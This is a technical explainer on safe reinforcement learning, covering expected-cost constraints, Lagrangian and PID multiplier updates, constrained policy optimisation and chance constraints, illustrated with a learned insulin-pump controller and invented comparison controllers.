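# Training learned controllers to limit rare failures: chance constraints, conditional value at risk, safety margins and their cost in average performance

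## Why a good average can hide rare failures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm, a car or a drug pump. It receives a numerical reward for how well things go and adjusts itself to collect more. The rule it learns is called a controller or a policy. The usual aim is to make the total reward as high as possible on average. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this aim "risk-neutral" because it compares controllers only by their average performance, and they note that most of the literature adopts it. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about harm, because a controller with a high average reward can still occasionally cause a disaster.

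### A learned insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose it themselves. Too little insulin does damage over years, and too much can lead to coma or death. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained controllers on 30 simulated patients to run an insulin pump without human help.

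Every five minutes the controller receives a *state*, which here means the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and outputs an *action*, the size of the next dose. The policy is the mapping from states to actions, in this case a neural network. The controller isn't given meal times, so it has to infer meals from the glucose curve. One complete run, ten days long in the tests, is an *episode*. The reward at each step is minus a risk score, which climbs faster when glucose is too low than when it is too high. For example, 70 mg/dL scores as badly as 280. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its *return*.

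Harm can also be measured separately from reward. In the setup that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes, the environment returns both a reward and a *cost*, and each is added up over the episode. For the pump, the cost might be the number of minutes blood glucose spends below 70 mg/dL. Fox and colleagues instead included the harm in the reward, which has consequences discussed below.

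The *safe set* is the set of states that the designer accepts, and a *failure* is an episode that leaves this set or exceeds its cost budget. Fox and colleagues counted a catastrophic failure when glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, where recovery is highly unlikely. The number of failures depends heavily on this threshold. With a threshold of 70 mg/dL, the usual cutoff for low blood sugar, at least half of one controller's episodes would have been failures, since its median episode spent about 1% of the time below that level.

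A state can be in the safe set and still lead to an unsafe one. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates the safe set from the "feasible set", the states from which a given controller stays safe. A patient with a blood glucose of 110 mg/dL and three overlapping insulin doses still to take effect is in the safe set but quite possibly not in the feasible set.

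The baseline for the learned insulin pump controllers was a PID controller, the standard unlearned kind, which sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is moving. One learned controller, pre-trained on one patient and then adjusted to another, had a median risk score of 6.83, against 8.86 for PID (lower is better). It failed catastrophically in 0.22% of episodes, against 0.12% for PID. That is 20 failures against about 11, each out of 9,000 episodes, so luck could account for much of the gap, but there was no sign that the better median came with fewer failures. Another learned controller, trained from scratch on each patient, beat PID on both measures (6.50 and 0.07%), so the median score alone doesn't show how often a controller will fail.

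A result from the same experiments makes the point more sharply. Training passes through many versions of a controller, and somebody has to decide which one to keep. When Fox and colleagues kept the version with the lowest risk score on ten days of validation data, nearly a fifth of the test episodes ended in catastrophe. When they first threw out every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL, and only then took the lowest score, the rate fell to 0.07%. (The simulated patients never eat something sweet when their glucose drops, as real ones do, which is why the paper calls these failures serious but manageable.)

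### What training does with a rare failure

A common way to train a controller is the policy gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes as tuning the policy's parameters directly for expected return. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, often a bell curve around a preferred value, and the program draws each action from it at random. The program runs a batch of episodes, records the return of each, and slightly adjusts the network's weights so that actions taken in better-than-average episodes become more likely and actions taken in worse ones become less likely. It repeats this thousands of times, using the updated network for each new batch. The pump controllers used a more elaborate related method, with additional networks that estimate future reward, but that method also shifts the policy towards whatever gives a high return on average.

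Suppose a controller fails once in 200 episodes. A batch of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no failure, and after such a batch the update strengthens risky actions along with good ones, because none of them led to a failure. A batch that contains a failure produces a large update in the opposite direction. These updates eventually balance correctly, but that can take a very large number of batches. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes it fell about once in 110,000. At that rate, 300,000 episodes would produce only about three falls to learn from.

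### Three controllers

The main difficulty, though, would remain even if unlimited training data removed all sampling noise and made every average exact. Here are three invented controllers for the same task.

| Controller | Return in an ordinary episode | Return in a failure | Share of episodes that fail | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −200 | 2% | 94 |
| B | 90 | −200 | 0.5% | 88.55 |
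| C | 100 | −2,000 | 0.5% | 89.5 |

Ordinary training selects A because its mean, 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 94, is the highest. But A fails four times as often as B or C. B gives up 10 points in every ordinary episode in exchange for fewer failures. C matches A in ordinary episodes and fails as rarely as B, but each of its failures scores −2,000, which is ten times as bad. Someone who looked only at the last column would rank C slightly above B and miss this difference.

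Which controller a designer should choose depends on whether the concern is how often things go wrong or how badly. A limit on the probability of failure and a limit on the average of the worst outcomes can each rule out A, but they may lead to different replacements.

The average counts each failure at the value the reward assigns it, multiplied by how often it happens. If a failure of A or B scored −563 instead of −200, the two would tie, and anything worse would put B ahead. Some designers therefore increase the penalty for failure. Fox and colleagues had to, because their reward was always negative, so the quickest way to a high total was to end the episode early by driving glucose to a dangerous level. They added a penalty of −100,000 for that, and on a subset of six patients the catastrophic failure rate dropped from 4.2% to 0.2%.

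Nobody could have predicted the 0.2% from the −100,000 penalty before training. Designers can usually say how often they would tolerate a failure, but rarely how much reward to deduct for one, and they learn what failure rate a given penalty produces only after training with it.

### Turning a limit into a price

Constrained optimisation lets the designer state the limit and leaves the price to the mathematics. The problem becomes: among the controllers that keep some measure of harm at or below a limit d, find the one with the highest expected return. The standard device for this is the Lagrange multiplier, a number λ (zero or more) that charges for harm:

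L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

Here π is the controller, R(π) is its expected return, and C(π) is the measure of harm, for instance the expected cost. When λ is fixed, maximizing L is ordinary training with a modified reward, which is the old reward minus λ times the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes much of the popularity of expected-cost limits to the fact that reward and cost merge into a single sum that existing algorithms can handle.

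A fixed λ is no better than a penalty set by hand, so the benefit comes from adjusting it during training. λ rises while the controller is over the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls, to zero at the lowest, while the controller is under it. The value at which λ settles measures how much the expected return would rise if the limit were slightly looser. If the limit is 10 minutes of low glucose per episode and λ settles at 3, raising the limit to 11 minutes would raise the expected return by about 3. If λ settles at zero, the limit did not reduce the return, and the controller would have met it anyway.

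The formula has the same form whether C stands for average cost, the probability of failure or the average of the worst outcomes, although some of these are much harder to estimate and to train on than others. If C is the average cost, the formula limits only that average, which can still hide rare failures.

### Where bad outcomes come from

A bad episode has three possible origins, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a single step of the world as

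next state = f\*(state, action) + w

where f\* is the true behaviour of the system, which the learner does not know, and w is random noise. Things can go wrong through w, through the action, or through a mistaken idea of f\*.

The variable w stands for chance in the environment, known as aleatoric uncertainty. For the pump, it is sensor noise and the number, size and timing of meals. For a car, *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, which make journey times vary even for a driver with a perfect map. More data will not reduce this uncertainty, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out, so a controller can only allow for it when choosing actions.

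The controller's own randomness enters through its actions. Training needs some of it, because a program that never tries anything new cannot find out what works. Baeldung, a computer-science tutorial site, illustrates the danger with the cliff walk from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. A walker crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for stepping off. The shortest path runs along the edge. If one move in ten is random and a quarter of the random moves go towards the drop, a ten-step walk along this path ends in a fall about 22% of the time. Without random moves, the same path is safe. Fox and colleagues removed this randomness from the pump after training, drawing doses at random in training but using the middle of the distribution in tests. Removing it can make a controller worse, however, because random policies can be provably better when the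 controller sees only part of the state, as Murphy notes.

The remaining cause is a wrong model of the world, an error about f\*. The controller may do exactly what it learned, with ordinary luck, and still cause harm because the real system behaves differently from the one it trained on. This kind of ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) shrinks with more data, provided the data come from the relevant conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe-training algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Controllers that had met their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke them on new patients whose bodies handled insulin differently. This happened across diabetes types, age groups and families of algorithm. The pump figures above don't account for this problem. Fox and colleagues trained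 and tested each controller on the same simulated patient, so the 0.22% failure rate reflects unlucky meals and noisy sensors but not any gap between the simulator and a real body.

### What "approximately safe" means

Wachi and colleagues distinguish requirements that must hold with probability 1 from weaker requirements that allow failure with a small probability. In many real tasks, only the weaker kind can be met, because an unlucky enough run of disturbances can make any controller fail. The term *approximately safe* refers to this weaker kind.

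How rare failures are depends on the length of an episode as well as the percentage of episodes that fail. When Fox and colleagues shortened their test episodes from ten days to three, the number of catastrophic failures fell from 20 to 5. If episodes are independent, a 0.22% chance of failure per ten days becomes a nearly 8% chance of at least one failure over a year of continuous use.

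## Limits on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the average cost of an episode. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in essentially this form:

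maximise R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over the episodes that controller π produces, and r and c are the reward and cost at step t. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, which keeps the sums finite when an episode has no end. But it also discounts late harm, so with γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 500 steps into an episode counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Benchmarks use episodes that end, and usually apply the limit to the undiscounted total cost.

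The standard test tasks come from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In a typical task, a simulated robot spends 1,000 steps moving towards goals across a floor scattered with hazards. Each step in contact with a hazard usually adds 1 to the cost, and a common limit is 25 per episode.

### Why this is the usual choice

Costs add up over steps exactly as rewards do, so the mathematics of expected return carries over. If someone knows the system's dynamics and can list its states and actions, the problem even has an exact solution. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the controller takes action a in state s, with each visit discounted by γᵗ. Then

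R = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and C = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

The x values can't be arbitrary, because visits to a state have to come from somewhere. For every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

where p₀ is the probability of starting in s′, P is the probability of moving there, and the last sum runs over all states and actions. Everything here is linear in x, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves to the optimum. The controller then follows from x: in state s, it takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s.

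The best solution may choose between controllers at random. If each failure causes damage of 200 for controllers A and B in the previous section's table, and 2,000 for C, their expected damage per episode is 4, 1 and 10. Under a limit of 3, only B complies, with a mean return of 88.55. Choosing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 in each episode gives an expected damage of exactly 3 and raises the mean return to about 92.2.

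A robot with continuous sensor readings has too many states to list, and nobody knows its exact dynamics. In this setting, training can use a Lagrange multiplier λ to impose the limit on expected cost.

### Primal-dual training

Primal-dual training alternates between updating the controller (the primal variable) and updating λ (the dual variable). In the version that Stooke and colleagues use, one round goes as follows:

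1. Run the current controller for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Compute the average total cost per episode, Ĉ.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Update the controller's network to increase return minus λ times cost. Divide this objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't cause a huge change in the network.
5. Start again with the new controller.

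Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and the average cost in a batch is 65. Then λ rises by 0.4. After ten such batches it has risen by 4, so the penalty for each unsafe step is four points of reward larger than before. If the average cost then drops to 20, each batch lowers λ by only 0.05.

Step 4 most often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes in a single update. The combination is called PPO-Lagrangian.

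Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proved in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that replacing the limit on harm with a penalty weighted by λ leaves an arbitrarily small gap between the two problems if the network is flexible enough. It is harder to find the right λ, and to hold the controller at the limit once λ is close to that value.

Language-model training also uses this formulation. Safe RLHF, which Wachi and colleagues cite as a representative case, fine-tunes a model on human judgements of how helpful and how harmful its answers are. The reward measures helpfulness, the cost measures harmfulness, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two during training.

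### Oscillation and its remedies

During primal-dual training, the average cost often swings above and below the limit because λ accumulates past violations. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The penalty is then too high and pushes the cost well below the limit. λ then falls until the cost rises back above the limit, and by that time λ is too low.

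Control engineers have long known that controllers tend to oscillate when they respond only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual λ update uses only this term and leaves out the other two terms of a PID controller, such as the insulin pump's baseline controller.

The three-controller example has a related problem that better timing of λ would not fix. With a damage limit of 3, A and B tie when λ is about 1.82. Any lower value selects A, which exceeds the limit, and any higher value selects B, which is more cautious than necessary. The linear program's mixture appears only as an average over many rounds of training, but the designer has to save one controller at the end. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar all-or-nothing effect in λ itself. For a fixed controller, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact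 best response is "bang-bang", meaning that λ goes to zero or to its maximum. The paper instead uses an objective whose optimum can lie between these extremes.

Swings in cost during training matter most when training happens on real equipment. In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) distinguish learning a controller that is safe once trained from staying safe while learning it, and the standard guarantees cover only the trained controller. The proofs also require the multiplier λ to change more slowly than the controller, so training may pass through many unsafe controllers, as Stooke and colleagues note.

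Their remedy adds the two missing parts:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Δ is the current excess over the limit, Ĉ − d. I is the running sum of past excesses, with the sum kept at or above zero. D is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. The K values are weights that the designer chooses. Because D is positive whenever the cost rises, λ can increase before the cost exceeds the limit.

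Stooke and colleagues tried four limits, from 50 to 200, on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons, and the Δ term damped the swings at all of them. A large enough step size for the ordinary update also removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes from batch to batch and the return was lower.

Later results for PID multipliers are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reported no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compared both with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. On a task with a simulated car, the controller was over its limit for about 90% of training with the ordinary update, 85% with PID and 50% with ADRC. On another task, PID did worse than the ordinary update,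 at 71% against 58%, while ADRC was over the limit for 47% of training.

The controller's learning rate can also adapt. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) tested fixed values of λ on a simulated driving task. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1, while 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate as λ grows. In four simulated environments, it matched or beat constant learning rates, and training was more stable. Their convergence analysis assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the network's weights, roughly a bowl with one lowest point, which is not true of neural networks in general.

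### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an alternative, CPO, that is designed to keep the controller within the limit at every update. As *TRC* (2023) describes it, each update solves for the controller with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit.

Both estimates use episodes from the current controller. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates how much more cost follows from it than from the controller's average behaviour in that state. It then weights this *cost advantage* by how much more or less often the new controller would take the action. It treats reward the same way. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the new controller has to stay close to the current one because the estimates match the true quantities in value and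 slope there, but can become less accurate further away. CPO therefore confines each update to a *trust region*, which caps how much the action probabilities may change on average. It also approximates return and cost as linear and the distance between controllers as quadratic, which makes the problem quick to solve.

CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit:

excess cost ≤ √(2ρ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

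Here ρ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new controller has in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, it is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The bound also holds only for the exact problem, and the approximations add further error.

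CPO has performed modestly in experiments. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier Safety Gym comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark across many simulated robots, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO-type methods kept rewards close to those of unconstrained training but gave up safety to do so, particularly on robots with many joints.

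### How often trained controllers meet the limit

Spoor and colleagues ran PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four about navigating around hazards and four about running under a speed limit. They used two cost limits per task and trained ten controllers with different random seeds for each combination, for 35 million steps each. They compared the ordinary λ update, a PID update, and a fixed λ that they chose for each limit after trying 25 values. The table shows how many of the 16 combinations of task and limit ended training with an average cost over the limit.

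| How λ was set | Combinations over the limit | Largest relative excess |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 | 27.75 against a limit of 25 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 27.47 against a limit of 10 |
| Fixed λ | 7 of 16 | 506 against a limit of 400 |

Spoor and colleagues tested the PID update at one setting, with K_P at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, whereas Stooke's main experiments used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned PID update would perform.

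These counts are based on averages over ten seeds, and an average below the limit can include individual runs above it. On the one-legged "Hopper" with a limit of 25, the ordinary update averaged 24.54 with a standard deviation of 6.23. If the runs follow a bell curve, nearly half of them exceeded the limit. On the "Circle" task with the same limit, the average was lower, at 19.94, and the same calculation gives about a quarter.

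One would expect this from the update rule. Unless λ has fallen to zero, it stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, so training pushes the average cost toward the limit, and noise determines whether a run ends above or below it. PPO-Lagrangian results in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) fit this explanation. With a limit of 20 on six tasks, average costs ranged from 18.50 to 20.78, and two exceeded the limit. A designer who needs most runs to comply would have to train with a stricter limit than the real one.

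### When the average is within the limit

Suppose the limit is an average of 25 steps in contact with hazards per 1,000-step episode. A controller that touches hazards for 25 steps in every episode meets this limit, but so does one that avoids them in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in contact with a hazard.

Small samples make the second controller hard to recognise. In a batch of 20 episodes, its average cost is zero about 60% of the time and at least 50 otherwise, so it is never 25. Tests can have the same problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a standard protocol that classes a controller as safe if its average cost over the test episodes is within the limit. It uses 20 test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper notes that this measures average episode cost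 and does not show that the controller satisfies the constraint in every state.

Experiments show milder versions of this pattern. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car in six runs of 200 episodes each. About 79% of the episodes stayed within the cost limit, and 7.6% exceeded it by less than a factor of four. The other 13.2% had costs more than four times the limit, so most of the violations were large.

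Lowering the average cost doesn't necessarily lower the cost of the worst episodes either. On a Safety Gym driving task, *Saute RL* reported an average cost of 19.88 for unconstrained training, with the worst 1% of episodes costing about 68 or more. A PID multiplier lowered the average to 13.72, but the threshold for the worst 1% rose to 83. With CPO, the average was 16.75 and the threshold was 73. The increases in the threshold may be due to chance, but neither method lowered it.

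The same thing happens with the three invented controllers. An expected-damage limit of 5 rules out C, whose expected damage is 10, and allows A (4) and B (1). Training then selects A because it has a higher return than B, even though A fails most often of the three. This choice is reasonable if the designer cares about total damage, since C does two and a half times as much as A, but not if the designer wanted failures to be rare.

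### Are expected-cost limits suitable for safety-critical uses?

The argument that they are not has four premises:

1. In a safety-critical use, the requirement applies to individual episodes. One patient's fatal overdose is not offset by 39 patients with perfect glucose.
2. An expected-cost limit restricts only the average over episodes.
3. Controllers with the same average cost can differ greatly in how often and how badly they fail.
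4. Among controllers that comply, training selects the one with the highest return, so it has no reason to favour the one with fewer or milder failures.

A controller can therefore satisfy a limit on expected cost and still be unacceptable. Wachi and colleagues make a similar point by saying that expectation-based constraints concern "averaged" safety.

The third premise is arithmetic, and the fourth follows from the objective. Whether the first holds depends on the application. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's parts as a reason to limit cost, and the average is a sensible measure of wear because small amounts add up.

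Costs are never negative, so a limit d on the average cost also limits how often extreme episodes can occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode costs k or more is at most d/k. With a limit of 25, at most 2.5% of episodes can cost 1,000 or more, which is exactly the rate of the one-in-forty controller. That restriction is far too weak for most safety-critical uses.

An expected-cost limit can control how often failures occur if it is tight enough. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, any episode that leaves the safe set has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the expected cost. A limit of 0.001 would therefore guarantee at most one failure per 1,000 episodes on average. Paternain and colleagues base their training method on a limit of this kind. The same argument gives no useful bound for a limit of 25, because a probability cannot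 exceed 1 anyway.

A tight limit can reject controllers that are safe enough. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a controller that fails once in 10,000 episodes and stays unsafe for 100 steps each time has an expected cost of 0.01 per episode. That is ten times a limit of 0.001, even though the designer would accept a failure rate ten times higher.

Training also becomes harder, because rare failures make the updates of λ as noisy as those of the controller. λ falls slightly after every batch without a failure, even if the controller is unsafe, and jumps after the occasional batch with one. A batch would need about 10,000 episodes to contain even ten failures at the permitted rate.

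## Chance constraints: limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits how often a controller may fail. It has two main forms. One requires the system to stay in the safe set S for the whole episode, from step 0 to step T:

P(s₀, s₁, …, s_T are all in S) ≥ 1 − δ

The other accepts some harm, but requires the total cost of the episode to stay within a budget d:

P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

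In both forms, δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 1%, one episode in a hundred may fail on average. The safe-set form is the special case of the budget form where every unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is zero. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the budget form and allows several constraints, each with its own cost, budget and δ.

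The budget form distinguishes between the previous section's two robots, which both averaged 25 steps per episode in contact with hazards. With a budget of 25 steps, the robot that spends 25 steps in contact every episode never fails. The robot whose contact all occurs in one episode out of forty fails in 2.5% of episodes, so it violates a limit of δ = 1%.

### Whole episodes and single steps

The safe-set form above is a *joint* chance constraint, because it covers all steps together. A weaker version limits each step separately, requiring P(sₜ is in S) ≥ 1 − δ for every t, and can allow a much higher chance of failure over a whole episode. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and the steps are independent, an episode of 100 steps fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Under the same assumptions, the insulin pump, which takes 2,880 steps in ten days, fails with probability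 of about 94% over that period.

Real steps are rarely independent. For example, one low glucose reading usually follows another. In general, the probability of at least one failure lies between the largest of the per-step probabilities and their sum. For 100 steps at 0.1% each, the per-step limit alone only places it between 0.1% and 10%.

Per-step limits are still popular, partly because no controller may be able to satisfy a joint constraint on a system that runs indefinitely. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that, under mild assumptions, such a system is certain to leave the safe set eventually. They consider the joint form more meaningful for tasks that end. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use an intermediate form in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which requires that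 whenever the system is in a safe state, the next T steps must all be safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Enforcing the constraint through expected cost

Standard training methods work with expected sums, so designers often enforce a chance constraint through a limit on expected cost. As the previous section showed, the failure probability cannot exceed the expected cost if every unsafe step costs 1. With N as the number of unsafe steps in an episode,

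P(failure) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

so keeping E[N] at or below δ satisfies the chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Paternain and colleagues express the same limit as an average fraction of safe steps, which has to be at least 1 − δ/(T+1).

The limit on E[N] is a *surrogate constraint*, an easier requirement that stands in for the one the designer wants. The previous section gave an example in which a limit of this kind was too strict. How much too strict it is depends on how long failures last:

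E[N] = P(failure) × (average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode)

If each failed episode spends 50 steps unsafe, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], at δ limits the failure probability to δ/50. A designer who would accept a 1% failure rate gets a controller restricted to 0.02%, and may lose return unnecessarily. The surrogate is exact only if every failed episode has a single unsafe step, for instance because the episode ends there.

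The surrogate based on Boole's inequality can also rank controllers in the wrong order. In an example from Schmid and colleagues, one controller has a 10% chance of failing at the first of three steps, after which it stays unsafe. Another has a 20% chance of failing, but only at the last step. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second controller scores better on the surrogate even though it is twice as likely to fail. Sometimes no controller satisfies the surrogate. In the same paper's simulated fishery, the aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 periods while keeping a 75% chance that the stock never falls below a critical level. Some fishing plans meet this requirement, but none meets the version based on Boole's inequality.

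Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much return the substitution can lose:

best return under the chance constraint − best return under the surrogate ≤ λδT/(T+1)

Here λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the surrogate problem, with the limit written as an average fraction of safe steps. The proof compares the surrogate with a looser limit:

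1. If a controller satisfies the chance constraint, at least 1 − δ of its episodes are safe throughout. On average, then, at least 1 − δ of its steps are safe.
2. The best return under the chance constraint therefore cannot exceed the best return under a limit of 1 − δ on the average fraction of safe steps.
3. The surrogate demands 1 − δ/(T+1) instead. The two limits differ by δT/(T+1).
4. λ is the return gained per unit by which the surrogate limit is loosened. This gain per unit can only shrink as the limit gets looser, so the total gain is at most λ times the difference.

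The last step assumes that the policy class can represent any policy, meaning any way of assigning action probabilities to states. A neural network only approximates this, which adds an error that a larger network can reduce.

If an episode has 1,000 steps, δ is 1% and λ is 500, the loss is at most about 5 points of return. λ looks large because one unit of this limit covers the whole range from no safe steps to all steps safe. Judging by the bound, the two problems become equivalent as δ approaches zero, but λ depends on δ and is large when safety is hard to achieve. A designer also has to solve the surrogate problem before knowing λ.

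### Why the constraint is hard to optimise

The linear program for expected-cost limits works because expected return and expected cost depend only on x(s, a), the expected number of times the controller takes action a in state s. The probability of failure depends on more than x(s, a).

A route has two stretches, each with a fast, unsafe lane and a slow, safe one, and an episode fails if the controller takes a fast lane at least once. One controller independently takes the fast lane with probability 10% on each stretch, so it fails in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of episodes. Another takes the fast lane on both stretches in 10% of episodes and on neither in the rest, so it fails in 10% of episodes. Both controllers have the same x values, the same average travel time and the same expected number of unsafe stretches, 0.2, so no limit on expected cost can distinguish them.

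The better controller needs memory because the car's position on the second stretch doesn't determine the best lane. The fast lane there adds to the failure probability only if the episode has been safe so far. In the budget form, the controller must remember how many unsafe steps the episode has used. With a budget of 25, an episode that has used 10 can take a shortcut with five unsafe steps and stay within the budget, but one that has used 22 would fail.

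This problem can be solved by adding the missing information to the state. For the safe-set form, Schmid and colleagues add a flag b that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set. The probability of a safe episode is then the expected value of b at the end, which ordinary dynamic programming can handle. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same flag to restore the linear program. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a second flag, which equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. If that step has a cost of 1 and later unsafe steps have a cost of 0, the expected cost exactly equals the failure probability, which removes the factor of 50.

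For the budget form, the extra variable is the remaining budget, which falls by the cost of each step. Because it can take many values, exact methods quickly come to need a lot of computation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked a running total of this kind for a simulated robot, and the grid of 2,500 positions grew to 562,500 states.

Training is also difficult because the feasible set, which contains the controllers that satisfy the constraint, is not convex. In a convex set, anything halfway between two members is also a member. But if a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two steering commands sends it straight into the obstacle. Training that improves a controller by small adjustments can get stuck on the worse side, since every path to the better one leads through controllers that violate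 the constraint. Neural networks have this problem under expected-cost limits too, but the x values still give a convex description of the problem in that case. Under a chance constraint, they do so only if the state includes the flag or the remaining budget.

Non-convexity can also cause a *duality gap*, a difference between the best return under the constraint and the value the Lagrangian method gives at the optimal λ. Chen and colleagues show that λδT/(T+1) bounds this gap as well, under the same assumption about the policy class.

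Failure is also all-or-nothing, so a count of failures doesn't show which small change to an action would help. The algorithms in the next section address this problem.

### Why randomising can help

Under a chance constraint, as under an expected-cost limit, the best solution may choose between controllers at random. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two paths to a goal. The careful path has an expected expense of 20 and a failure probability of 0.5%. The fast path has an expected expense of 10 but fails with probability 1.5%. If the limit δ on the failure probability is 1%, only the careful path complies. But a vehicle that chooses its path with a single fair coin toss at the start also complies, with a failure probability of exactly 1%, and its expected expense is only 15.

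Each controller is a point on a chart of failure probability against expense. Choosing between two controllers at random gives a point on the straight line between them, and the odds determine where on the line it falls. Randomising helps when a point on such a line has a lower expense than every single controller with the same failure probability. Ono and colleagues prove that the saving equals the duality gap. They also show that a problem with K constraints never needs a mixture of more than K + 1 controllers, so a problem with one chance constraint needs at most two.

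In each state s, the *flipping-based policy* of Shen and colleagues chooses randomly between two candidate actions, taking the first with probability w(s). Two are enough, which can be seen by plotting each available action by the probability that the coming steps will be safe after it and the expected return that follows. Random choices among the actions fill in the region between these points, and the best point that meets the safety limit lies on the region's edge, on a line between at most two actions. When the allowed probability of failure δ is zero, randomizing doesn't help, because an average of several probabilities can be 100% only if each of them is.

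In one simulation, a point had to reach a goal beyond several dangerous regions, with the allowed probability of failure, δ, set at 17%. The deterministic controller always went around the regions and had a mean reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy sometimes cut through the middle and otherwise took a more cautious detour, which raised the mean to 1.83. The advantage disappeared when δ was above about 22%, because a deterministic controller could take the middle route every time and stay within the limit.

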